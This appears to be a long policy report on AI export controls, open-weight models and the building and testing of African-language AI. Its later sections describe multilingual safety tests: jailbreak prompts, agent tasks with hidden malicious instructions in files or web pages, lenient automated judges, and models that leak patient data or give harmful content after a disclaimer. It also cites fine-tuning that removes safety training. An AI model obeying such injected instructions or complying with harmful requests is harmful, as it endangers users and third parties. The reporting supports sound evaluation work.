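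The mechanism is plausible, but Gomes's evidence for it is indirect. One example is a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This shows that people evade controls on hardware, which is much harder to copy than a model. Another is a Gartner survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that staff were using AI tools their organisation had banned, but those tools were still legal and easy to access. Gomes also cites the two million public models on the website Hugging Face, but that number would probably have grown without any restrictions.

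Better evidence comes from China. Within hours of Anthropic's ownership rule, the Chinese company Zhipu released a kit for moving Claude users to its own model, with 20 million free tokens. The year before, Alibaba had made a similar offer after OpenAI restricted Chinese developers. Critics of the June shutdown made the same point about open-source developers in China, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Rivals are quick to court users who have lost access, but their offers don't show how many users left for good. Traffic figures from before, during and after those three weeks in June would be much better evidence than smuggled chips.

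The case for restricting access rests on what the strongest models can do in a cyberattack. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, using its coding tool against about thirty companies and agencies. The tool did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and humans stepped in only at a few decision points. Mythos Preview was much more capable. Gorsky cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that the model solved about 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could finish before April 2025. A delay before general release gives defenders time to find and repair flaws that attackers would otherwise find first. Countries with few security staff would benefit even if they never used the model, since their banks and ministries mostly run the same software as everyone else's.

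The delay is short, however. Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and some of those may be open-weight. That is enough time to fix a lot of software if the right people have the model. But the first group Anthropic gave access to was entirely American. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency joined later, but Gorsky reported in June 2026 that no African government, telecoms operator or university had joined. Gorsky calls this a lock that no African decision can open. The later additions suggest that access is less closed than that, and Gorsky also recommends negotiating with the companies that hold these models.

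Even with access to the tool, skilled people would still be needed to check what it finds and repair the software. The most recent national counts Gorsky found, from 2023, were 8,352 cybersecurity professionals in Nigeria and 482,985 in the United States.

Both sides can therefore be right about different models. A few months' delay for Mythos 5 seems justified, because its hacking ability was new and hard to get elsewhere. The evidence for withdrawing Fable 5 was much weaker, because cheaper models could produce the same exploit. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Dilyn Loveless defends the government's legal position because export controls have always covered intangible technology as well as goods. That may show that the government had the power to act, but it doesn't make nationality a good test of danger.

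Medina (2026) argues in *A nacionalidade como critério de exclusão de acesso* that a rule based on nationality ignores what people do, whom they work for and whether they pose any risk. Such a rule shuts out a security team at a Brazilian hospital and lets in an American criminal. Medina goes too far in concluding that there was no risk to regulate, since this relies on the word of Anthropic, the company subject to the order. But a rule that vetted organisations and their reasons for wanting the model would give more protection than a nationality rule, and it could allow access for defenders in Accra or São Paulo.

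Gomes proposes building controls into the chips. A chip could keep a secure record of the programs it runs, or refuse very large jobs that nobody has approved, and an international body similar to the one that inspects nuclear sites would oversee the system. In principle, this would let countries share models widely and still detect the worst uses. It would also make countries dependent on whoever controls the system. One tool Gomes lists is geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside permitted places. If misused, it would cut off access far more effectively than the June letter, since it would also stop the open-weight models that were supposed to be safe from foreign orders. I would want the international body in place before the chips, but the chips will probably come first.

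### What open weights secure

The US government cannot use a letter to remove a model that a university has already downloaded. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, made a similar commercial argument in Paris in June 2026, when he offered the company's Qwen models, which customers could keep behind their own firewalls, as an alternative to American ones.

Running a model takes less hardware than people often assume. The memory it needs is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one uses. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 54 gigabytes. Quantising the model to 4 bits, which means storing each parameter less precisely, cuts this to about 14 gigabytes but somewhat reduces its quality. The quantised model and its working space fit on one gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which can serve a small office or a research group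 but not a national service.

Open weights help even a team with no GPUs. Many companies rent out access to the same open-weight model, so if one closes the team's account, the team can take its prompts and fine-tuned version to another. With a closed model, a single owner controls access. Being able to switch is probably the most useful protection for a start-up in either region, and it costs almost nothing to arrange in advance.

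Renting is also getting cheaper, which weakens the case for owning hardware. Gomes cites Stanford University's estimate that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, OpenAI's leading model of 2022, fell more than 280-fold in under two years. Gomes points out that renters still depend on foreign companies, because their data travels to those companies' machines.

Downloaded models also have drawbacks. They lack information about events after their training, and other free models quickly surpass them, as Google's Gemma surpassed the Llama model on which Latam-GPT is built. The developer has no obligation to fix them or advise users, so the team running the model has to deal with any flaws. The developer may also decide not to release the next version.

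That team is also responsible for safety. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with ten harmful training examples, for less than 20 cents. The attack worked on both open models and closed models that allow fine-tuning, and Gomes concludes that restricting downloads misses the real problem. But the two cases are less alike than Gomes suggests, because the owner of a closed model can look for such attempts and close the account, while nobody can do that for a copy on a private machine.

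### A second supplier in Shanghai

Brazil has also joined the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025 and 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026. Exame links both this membership and Brazil's choice of American and Chinese partners for its supercomputers to a wish not to depend on one country.

Governments can use Chinese suppliers and models without joining the organisation. Huawei built an estimated 70% of Africa's 4G networks before the organisation existed, and anyone can download Qwen. Membership would be most valuable if it provided things that can't be downloaded, such as chips at a good price and engineers to make repairs on site. A country considering membership should ask for written commitments to provide them.

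Using a Chinese supplier also gives another government power over the service. *Soberania Cognitiva* (Coutinho, 2026) compares America's Cloud Act with China's 2017 national intelligence and cybersecurity laws, which give Beijing similar power over Chinese companies. Tsai conceded in Paris that nobody can fully trust a foreign government, and recommended using several suppliers.

Diversifying may limit access to American models. Gorsky notes that the countries controlling the strongest models also restrict Huawei, so American companies may now have a reason to deny access to African operators whose networks are built on Huawei equipment. Governments chose that equipment in the 2010s because it was cheap and quick to install and came with loans, and they could not have known that it might affect their access to AI. Brazil is making a similar choice now, knowing this risk.

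## African language models and benchmarks built on donated computing

African researchers who build and test language AI also depend on foreign companies, but often receive computing from them for free. Lelapa AI, a South African company, trained a language model using cloud credits. Masakhane, a grassroots network of researchers working on African languages, has used credits from OpenAI, Google and others to test how well commercial models handle those languages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compared how much control African researchers had in twelve projects that evaluated AI in African settings. Most of the projects needed little computing power, but few had any way to continue once the free resources ran out.

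### Models built on small budgets

In 2024 Lelapa AI released InkubaLM, which has 0.4 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for Latam-GPT. In *InkubaLM*, Tonja, Dossou and colleagues (2024) describe training the model from scratch on Swahili, Yoruba, Hausa, isiZulu and isiXhosa, plus some English and French. Starting from scratch let them build a tokenizer for these languages, an option the Latam-GPT team gave up by building on Llama.

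The training took eight A100 GPUs 16 days, or 3,072 GPU-hours. Adan and colleagues report that Microsoft donated the computing through its Azure cloud. Tonja and colleagues thank Microsoft for the credits but write that they trained the model on Google's cloud in Singapore. Microsoft's credits can't be spent on Google's cloud, so one of these statements is probably wrong. At the $2.65 an hour that Spheron charged for the newer H100 in November 2026, the same GPU-hours would cost about $8,000.

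Computing power probably didn't limit InkubaLM, and more GPUs would not have helped much without more text. The team had only 2.4 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what Meta used for Llama 3.1. By the rule of thumb used for Latam-GPT, one pass through that text takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, which a single A100 running at a third of its top speed could do in about 16 hours. The team used nearly 200 times as many GPU-hours, so it either went through the text many times or used the chips inefficiently.

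InkubaLM scored close to what guessing would give on two benchmarks. On AfriXNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, it scored 33.5, where guessing gives about 33%. On AfriMMLU, a set of four-option school and general-knowledge questions, it scored 26.2, where guessing gives 25%. *Lugha-Llama* (2025) reports a similar result from a later outside comparison, an average of 32.9 on AfriXNLI. Tonja and colleagues describe InkubaLM as comparable to much larger models. This is true of several models they tested, but mainly because those were also close to guessing. InkubaLM did have the best score of the seven models at recognising positive and negative opinions in Swahili.

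In 2025 Lelapa and Zindi, the African AI network, ran a contest to shrink the model. Africanews (2025) reported that 490 people from 61 countries took part and that the winners, all African, made it 75% smaller without hurting its performance. The model's performance was already low, but the contest gave people practice in making models run on cheap hardware. Others have continued the work on local languages. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026), for example, presents a new open collection of text and a model for South African languages.

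Sunbird AI in Uganda got much better results by adapting an existing model. In *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned separate copies of Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight speech-to-text model, on amounts of transcribed Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, ranging from one hour to 1,400 hours. They measured each copy's word error rate, roughly the share of words it gets wrong.

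Unmodified Whisper had an error rate of 44%. Training it on one hour of speech raised the rate to 48%, but 50 hours cut it to 12.5%, 200 hours to 9.8% and all 1,400 hours to 7.1%. Most of the improvement came from the first 50 hours, which is encouraging for languages with few recordings. The test recordings were clean, with one speaker at a time, so errors would probably be higher in a noisy market.

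The speech recognition model for Kikuyu, a Kenyan language, had a median error rate of 26% after training on 270 hours of speech, far worse than the Kinyarwanda model trained on 200 hours. The researchers checked the worst Kikuyu results and found unclear or noisy reference transcripts in 39% of them, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the transcripts.

Adan and colleagues report that a Hewlett Foundation grant paid for the GPUs and that the total was about 20 GPU-hours. That figure matches only the longest training run. The eight Kinyarwanda runs add up to about 86 hours, which would cost around $230 at Spheron's H100 price, or about $1,200 at the African price of May 2026. Transcribing 1,400 hours of speech costs far more than either amount. Fine-tuning has also worked well for Nigerian languages, cutting a speech model's error rate by up to 54% in *AfriVox* (2026).

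In *Advancing sentiment analysis for low-resourced african languages using pre-trained language models*, a South African team without a sponsor (Mabokela, Primus and Celik, 2025) collected more than 100,000 tweets in Sepedi, Sesotho, Setswana, isiXhosa and isiZulu. The team labelled each tweet in the collection, called SAfriSenti, by the feeling it expresses. To save native speakers work, it labelled many isiXhosa and isiZulu tweets automatically, using emojis and emotional words. It then fine-tuned existing models to recognise the feelings. The best combinations scored above 77% for isiXhosa and isiZulu and above 63% for the other three languages, on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms.

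The team used university computers and paid for some cloud time, and volunteers helped with the labelling. The work also depended on free access to tweets, which Twitter, now X, gave academics when the team began collecting in 2021. X has since ended that access, so another team could not repeat the collection on the same terms.

### Testing commercial models in African languages

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models. In 2024 most benchmarks were in English, and translating them automatically into African languages was unreliable. Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024) hired professional translators to create *IrokoBench*, which covers 17 African languages. For each language, it has up to 600 test questions in AfriXNLI, up to 500 in AfriMMLU and up to 250 in AfriMGSM, a set of school mathematics problems.

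The team paid for this with a grant from the Lacuna Fund, which the Rockefeller Foundation, Google's charity and a Canadian government agency set up to pay for data sets. Oracle, OpenAI, Google and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, provided the computing. The team had to apply separately to the fund and to each of the four companies.

*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) combines 22 data sets covering 15 tasks and 64 African languages, but 60% of the languages appear in fewer than five data sets. The team later extended the benchmark to models from 2024. Google and OpenAI provided credits, and Microsoft and Canadian research funds also supported the work.

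*Uhura* (Bayes, Azime and colleagues, 2024) tests language models in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. Translators from the Masakhane network translated two English tests, one on school science and one on common misconceptions in areas such as health, law and finance. The second is the closest of these benchmarks to safety testing, because a model that repeats a false belief about medicine in Hausa could hurt someone. OpenAI paid for the data sets and gave free API credits, and three of its staff were co-authors.

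All three benchmarks showed a large gap between English and African languages. The scores below are for models from 2024, and companies have since replaced all of them.

| Benchmark | Closed model | English | African languages | Open-weight model | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IrokoBench | GPT-4o | 86.9 | 59.0 | Gemma 2 27B | 76.3 | 37.1 |
| AfroBench, short version | GPT-4o | 85.1 | 66.0 | Gemma 2 27B | 80.6 | 43.5 |
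| Uhura, science | o1-preview | 99.5 | 92.4 | Gemma 2 27B | 95.0 | 42.9 |
| Uhura, misconceptions | o1-preview | 82.5 | 69.3 | Llama 3.1 70B | 75.6 | 43.7 |

The gap was widest for the open-weight models, which were close to the best closed models in English but far behind in African languages. Adelani and colleagues also found that machine-translating the questions into English narrowed the gap for Gemma, raising its average from 37 to 48. GPT-4o's average fell from 59 to 50, probably because the translation introduced errors and GPT-4o already understood many of the original questions.

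Small specialised models sometimes outperformed large general ones. On AfriXNLI, a 0.56-billion-parameter model trained on African languages scored 65.7, just ahead of GPT-4o. In AfroBench, models fine-tuned for one task averaged 70.4 on the tasks that had training data, compared with 58.9 for the best general model. A company that only needs to sort customer complaints in Yoruba may therefore do better with a few thousand labelled examples and one GPU than with a large commercial model.

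The donors influenced which models the researchers tested. Google and OpenAI gave credits to Ojo and colleagues for AfroBench, and the team tested only two closed models, one from each company. The team says that cost limited its choice of models and may have biased it. The IrokoBench team tested Anthropic's Claude without listing Anthropic as a donor, so researchers can include a company's models without credits from that company.

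There is no sign that donors suppressed results. Bayes and colleagues published findings unfavorable to OpenAI, including how much worse GPT-4o performed in African languages. But they left OpenAI's best model, o1-preview, out of one analysis because it was too expensive to run, even though OpenAI was providing free credits.

The best source of newer scores is the leaderboard for Sahara, a benchmark described in *Where Are We?* (2025). UBC NLP, a research group at the University of British Columbia, assembled the benchmark from public data sets. Google's Gemini 3 Pro leads with 55.7, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 51.9 and GPT-5 with 50.0. The best open-weight model, Cohere's Command A, has 29.9. These scores can't be compared directly with those in the table because the questions are different.

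Newer versions did not always score higher. GPT-5.1 scored 48.3, slightly below GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 37.1, below the older Claude Sonnet 4 at 40.8.

The AfroBench leaderboard has no models released in 2026. *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?* (Shikwambane, 2026), an April article on Lelapa's website, still used AfroBench as its evidence for the language gap. Someone has to rerun the tests to find out whether the gap has closed.

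### Who controls the tests

Adan and colleagues ask whether a team could continue its evaluation without anyone's permission. Their framework has four parts. Power covers authority over design and infrastructure. Access covers the terms of use, such as who is eligible and for how long. Adequacy is whether a test is rigorous and suits the place where people will use the AI. Independence is whether the team can choose what to test, publish the results, repeat the test and continue over time.

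They divide design authority into two levels. A team with framework authority sets the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score an answer. A team with content authority only supplies questions, data or translations under someone else's rules. The distinction is useful because a report may list an African institution as a partner when it only translated the material.

The researchers searched academic databases, policy reports and public code for African evaluation projects between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Three of them rated each project separately, then discussed disagreements until they agreed. The twelve are the six projects above, two international safety tests with Kenyan participation, three medical projects and a review of AI in African universities.

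| Project | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbird speech recognition | African-led | African-led | High |
| SAfriSenti | African-led | African-led | High |
| InkubaLM | African-led | Partial | Partial |
| AfroBench | African-led | External | Partial |
| IrokoBench | African-led | External | Partial |
| Uhura | African-led | External | Partial |
| Kenyan critique of a medical benchmark | African-led | None used | Of the critique only |
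| Review of AI in African universities | African-led | None used | Of the analysis only |
| International test of AI agents | Partial | External | Minimal |
| International test across languages | External | External | None |
| Study of medical chatbots and herbal remedies | External | External | Not assessed |
| Fetal ultrasound study | External | External | Not assessed |

Teams with only design authority reached partial independence at most. Only Sunbird and the SAfriSenti team, which had both kinds of authority, reached a high level. Adan and colleagues call cases like Uhura "dependent innovation" because African researchers design the test but can't run or repeat it without resources that others control. They use "extractive collaboration" for cases where outsiders control the infrastructure and most or all of the design.

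The paper acknowledges several limits to this result. It uses only public documents, which exclude private contracts and may omit roles that nobody wrote down. Its twelve projects are too few for statistical analysis, and the sample covers only projects with good public records. The link between infrastructure and independence is also partly built into the paper's definitions.

The "partial" rating largely follows from how partial independence is defined, which is controlling the design and publication while depending on infrastructure that someone can withdraw. A team that designs its own test and runs it on a company's credits therefore gets this rating whatever happened in practice.

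The ratings are also inconsistent. The authors count credits from a provider as partial infrastructure authority and rate InkubaLM that way, but they rate AfroBench, IrokoBench and Uhura as external, although those teams also used credits. If those three were rated "partial", only the critique and the review would have design authority and nothing else, and neither project ran a model. "African-led" is also a generous label for AfroBench, since most of its authors worked at Canadian universities.

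The comparison is still a useful description of what African teams have. Two of the twelve controlled their own resources, and all twelve relied on resources that would expire. The same paper also reviews the programmes that supply the credits and grants. None of them renews automatically, and the commercial ones don't disclose their rules on what researchers may publish. In December 2025 Cassava, the company with the GPUs in Cape Town, had no documented programme for AI researchers.

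Sunbird and the SAfriSenti team also had an easier task because they worked with models they could download. No team in the sample tested a closed commercial model and reached high independence. Doing both seems very difficult, because a team that paid full price would avoid a donor's influence, but the owner would still control the model.

Closed models work best in African languages. On the Sahara leaderboard, the best closed model scores about 26 points higher than the best open-weight model, so a ministry that wants a chatbot in Igbo will probably choose a closed one. This is a serious problem for oversight in Africa, because outside researchers can test a closed model only as long as its owner lets them.

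### What it costs to run a benchmark again

The cost of testing models through an API depends on six numbers:

cost = models × languages × questions × versions of the prompt × tokens per answer × price per token

Researchers try several versions of the prompt (the instructions around each question) because the wording can change the score. On AfriMMLU, GPT-4o averaged about 55 across five versions and 60 with the best one.

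Many African languages, as well as Quechua, need more tokens than English for the same content, and companies charge by the token. Solatorio, Stefanini Vicente and colleagues (2024), in *Double Jeopardy and Climate Impact in the Use of Large Language Models*, found that speakers of languages used in poorer countries pay more to use OpenAI's models for this reason. The models also translate many of these languages less well.

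In an example from *The Token Tax* (2025), a million GPT-4o tokens cost $5 to $20, so the same content costs $10 to $40 in a language that needs twice as many tokens. The paper also claims that doubling the tokens makes training four times as expensive. This seems too high, because developers train on pieces of text of a fixed length, so twice as many tokens means about twice the computation.

A test the size of IrokoBench, with 16 languages, 1,350 questions per language and five versions of each prompt, requires 108,000 answers per model. The estimates assume a price of $10 per million tokens, which is within the range for GPT-4o. The newest models may cost more or less, and the totals change in proportion. The estimates also assume that a question and a short answer take 200 tokens in English and 400 in an African language. The last row adds 2,000 tokens for the long reasoning that many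 newer models write before they answer.

| Type of answer | Tokens per answer | One model | Six models | Twelve new releases a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, if the text were English | 200 | $216 | $1,296 | $2,592 |
| Short, in African languages | 400 | $432 | $2,592 | $5,184 |
| With reasoning, in African languages | 2,400 | $2,592 | $15,552 | $31,104 |

The last column lists the cost of keeping the results up to date. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1 three months later. Three companies each working at that pace would release twelve models a year.

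The short-answer estimates are probably a little high. Ojo and colleagues paid about $2,500 per model to test GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on AfroBench, which has about 385,000 test items, roughly 18 times as many as this example. They spent another $1,200 on a service that runs open-weight models, for a total of about $6,200. They also made a shorter version with seven tasks and 14 African languages so that others could test new models more cheaply.

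In this example, reasoning makes each answer six times as expensive, while the extra tokens for African languages only double the price of a short answer. The added cost of using African languages may be smaller for reasoning models if they do most of their reasoning in English.

An African developer with the typical cloud budget of $1,000 a month could afford a year of short-answer reruns but not a year of reasoning reruns. A foundation could easily afford both. GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* contains 4,216 safety tests, which 307 people wrote in African languages and mixtures of languages. Running them at 2,400 tokens each would cost only about $100 per model, plus the cost of judging the answers.

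The labor costs more than the tokens. Adelani and colleagues paid $550 to translate 1,020 AfriXNLI sentence pairs in South Africa and $356 in Nigeria, or 54 and 35 cents per pair. At those rates, translating all of IrokoBench's questions into 16 languages would cost $11,000 to $16,000. The actual cost was probably higher, because the other questions are harder to translate and the team needed coordinators to check the work. A team would have to pay for translation again whenever it wrote new questions, which it needs because companies may train their models on the published ones. It also needs an engineer to keep the software working and check the answers.

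*UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI* (Whitehead, October 2026) reports that the UN Development Programme and the GSMA agreed to work together on AI in Africa, with access to computing power as the priority. More GPUs would do little for a team that tests closed models. Such a team needs a few tens of thousands of dollars a year for queries and a permanent salary for at least one person.

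## Kenya in the international safety tests

Kenya's government has tried another way to get models tested in a local language, by sharing the work with richer countries. Kenya belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, and Kenyan staff have worked on two of the network's three joint exercises. They judged how models behave in Swahili (called Kiswahili in the network's reports) and wrote new test tasks about fraud. No public document shows them running the models themselves.

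### The network and its only African member

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes started in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. No Latin American country is a member. Members compare testing methods, publish guidance and run joint tests.

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) notes that the new name drops "safety", which members explained as a "re-focus" on the science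 of testing. The change probably matters little to Kenya, because the joint exercises it took part in already focused more on improving methods than on rating models.

None of the published accounts explains why Kenya is the only African member. Diplomacy explains it better than technical strength, since South Africa was the only African country with a cloud region in 2023 and is home to Lelapa and the SAfriSenti team. Kenya's special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo, represented the country at the launch in San Francisco, according to Mabonga's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. Thigo had joined the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI a year earlier, as one of six Africans among 39 members. An article in the policy journal InterMedia credits the envoy's mandate with getting Kenya into meetings where most African countries have no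 seat. The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* describes a deliberate strategy of working through international bodies, where small countries have more influence than in one-to-one talks with big powers.

### Does Kenya have a safety institute?

The network's reports credit "Kenya AISI", short for AI safety institute, with the Swahili work. Adan and colleagues write that this institute has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, and lacks only documented compute, but they cite no document for the team or the mandate. The same four Kenyan names appear on the reports of both exercises, which is some evidence of a stable team.

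But in the summer of 2026 the Kenyan government was still planning to create an institute. Its draft AI policy, which was open for public comment from 21 July to 4 August according to Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya*, proposes a Kenya AI Safety Institute. The institute would check high-risk systems for bias, security and ethical compliance before wide use, according to Ogada (2026) in *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans' data*. Techpoint Africa adds that it would be independent and would attack models to find their weaknesses, build benchmarks and track incidents. CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, doesn't mention a safety institute in its survey of Kenya's AI governance, *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*.

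These accounts are compatible because the network admits "government mandated offices" as well as institutes, so a few officials can represent Kenya without a formal institute. Most likely, a small team acts as Kenya's safety institute abroad while a formal institute is still only planned. In September 2026 The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* still described the policy as forthcoming. Even after the government adopts it, the new safeguards will need an act of parliament to have legal force.

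### The first two exercises

The first joint exercise, a pilot in November 2024, measured ability more than safety. The United States, Britain and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, on three benchmarks. The American institute ran one that covered 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. The other members gave "input", but the pilot report doesn't name them, so Kenya's role, if any, is unknown.

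The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the full test, which had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 tried to make the model ignore its rules (jailbreaking), 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some prompts were harmless questions, included to check whether the models were too cautious.

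The institutes translated the prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, using machine translation and fluent speakers. Singapore then tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in all ten languages with its open-source software, Moonshot. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. Fluent speakers at the institutes judged the same answers, and their verdict overrode the model's when the two differed.

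On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Most languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of it. Jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Swahili, Japanese and Korean, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. But both models did worse on privacy in English than in the other languages.

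The Kenyan team found that the models often mixed Swahili with English, and sometimes repeated the question or answered a different one. Some answers opened with a legal warning and then gave part of the harmful information anyway, which a test that only looks for refusals would miss. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) makes the same criticism of existing multilingual benchmarks, which check whether the model refuses but miss cases where it goes along with a dangerous assumption.

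The two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in Swahili on the same type of harm. A Kenyan ministry choosing between them would want to know which was safer, but Vij and colleagues label the results only "Model A" and "Model B". The list of models is also doubtful. The researchers describe both as having 20 to 30 billion parameters, which is right for Gemma 2 27B, but the open-weight Mistral Large has 123 billion. Either the size is wrong or Singapore tested one of Mistral's smaller models.

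The automated judge seemed to work well in Swahili, which was not among the six languages where it disagreed with the human annotators more than 5% of the time. The highest rates of disagreement were in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). But the Kenyan team found obvious mistakes in the judge's Swahili results. In one case, the judge recorded that the model had not refused, even though its answer began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't").

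The low Swahili figure may also make the judge look more reliable than it is. The Japanese team notes that annotators could see the judge's verdicts while making their own, which tends to make people agree. For the next exercise, Singapore kept those verdicts off the main annotation sheet.

### Testing agents in Swahili

The third exercise, which the network published in July 2025, tested AI agents. Agents use tools, such as email or a payment system, to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report on the exercise's two parts in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity.

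For Singapore's part of the tests, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages. All the tools were simulated, so no agent could send real money or email. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, including some about phishing (fake messages that trick people into giving up passwords) and impersonation, and built the tools for them. The other tasks came from existing public benchmarks. Kenya also translated the whole set into Swahili, which was harder than translating questions because any name changed in a task also had to be changed in the tool's code.

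Two unnamed models acted as agents, a large closed one (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B). In some tasks the user openly asked for something harmful, and the agent passed only by refusing. In others, the user's request was harmless but a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction, which the agent had to ignore. The remaining tasks were harmless but vague requests that an agent could easily handle carelessly, for example by emailing private data to the wrong one of two people with the same name.

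Across all languages, Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average and Model B passed 23%. In Swahili, Model A passed 51% and Model B passed 20%. Together, the two models passed 35% of the tasks in Swahili and 41% in English, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The table breaks down the pass rates by type of task, which shows a larger problem than this average does. The Swahili rates come from the Kenyan team's counts, and the English rates come from the Japanese team, which annotated the same tasks in English.

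| Type of task | Tasks | Model A, English | Model A, Swahili | Model B, English | Model B, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful request | 93 | 49% | 33% | 33% | 13% |
| Harmless request, hidden malicious instruction | 38 | 66% | 79% | 8% | 32% |
| Harmless but vague request | 25 | 68% | 72% | 28% | 28% |

On openly harmful requests, one model scored 16 points lower in Swahili and the other 20 points lower. Model B didn't refuse any of the 29 Swahili requests to leak sensitive information. These gaps are too large to be chance, but the models' behaviour may not explain all of them. Answers that the annotators couldn't classify still counted in the total, so a mistranslated tool that crashed also lowered the score. Two teams of people may also have distinguished refusal from partial compliance differently.

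In Swahili, Model A passed all 13 fraud tasks that contained hidden instructions, compared with four in English and, according to the Australian team, about one in Mandarin. It's more likely that the hidden instructions stopped working after translation, or that the Kenyan annotators were more generous, than that the model is so much more alert in Swahili. If it had passed only four of these tasks, its overall pass rate in Swahili would have been 45% instead of 51%.

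The Kenyan team's notes on individual answers are at least as useful as the percentages. Model A, the safer of the two, agreed to share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who was asking or whether the patients had consented. Model B answered partly in English in about a quarter of the tasks, even though the users wrote in Swahili.

In the cybersecurity part, Britain, the EU and Australia ran two open-weight models on 119 hacking exercises, and Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped to analyse the results. The most useful finding for a poorer institute is that a much smaller test gives nearly the same result. The testers allowed ten attempts per exercise and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a ceiling of about 3 billion tokens per model. Uncertainty stopped falling after five attempts, and tokens beyond the first million barely improved the models' results. Limiting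 the test to five attempts of one million tokens each would cut the ceiling to a fifth.

### Why a bad automated judge matters

Two other models judged the agents in Singapore's part. Model C was large and closed, and Model D was smaller and officially supported only English. The judges disagreed with human annotators most in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. In Swahili, Model C disagreed on 38% of tasks and Model D on 42%. On Model B's fraud tasks, Model D disagreed 53% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

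It is less certain which languages are worst. The Australian team reported that D disagreed with the team's annotators on 65% of the Mandarin leak tasks, more than in any Swahili category, though the team may have counted finer distinctions than pass or fail. The human verdicts aren't perfect either. In the second exercise, four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw an answer again. There were probably few Swahili annotators, so part of the 40% may be their own mistakes.

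Even so, disagreement on this scale makes automated scores close to useless for comparing models. Suppose a judge gets the wrong answer on a fixed share of tasks, e, whether the agent behaved safely or not. The pass rate it reports will then be:

reported rate = true rate × (1 − e) + (1 − true rate) × e

With e at 40%, Model A's true rate of 51% in Swahili would come out as 50% and Model B's 20% as 44%, shrinking the gap from 31 points to 6. Someone reading only the judge's scores would think the two models were about equally safe, when Model A was two and a half times as likely to pass. Real judges make more mistakes on some models than on others, so the actual distortion could be smaller or larger.

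Seah and colleagues also found that the judges were more lenient than people in most languages, which is a dangerous kind of error. On openly harmful requests in English, Model C passed Model A 66% of the time, while the human annotators passed it 49%.

The network's own results are less affected because people checked the answers. Human checking is slow and expensive, so most developers and testers use automated judges for routine work. A regulator in Tanzania or Uganda, where Swahili is also an official language, would probably receive a single pass rate without knowing whether a Swahili reader had checked it. Ministries are worse off in countries that use languages the later exercises didn't cover, such as Hausa, Amharic or Quechua, because nobody there knows how unreliable the judge is. The later exercises also left out Spanish and Portuguese.

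Kenya's team recommended hiring more annotators fluent in Swahili and training judge models on Swahili examples. Singapore could also publish the judges' error rates for each language beside every score at almost no cost, because the institutes have already collected the data.

### How large is the safety gap between languages?

Other research also finds that safety training works less well in low-resource languages. Adan and colleagues cite Peppin and colleagues (2025), who show that models produce more harmful content in these languages, and Onuoha and colleagues (2026), who study gaps in the safety data for African languages.

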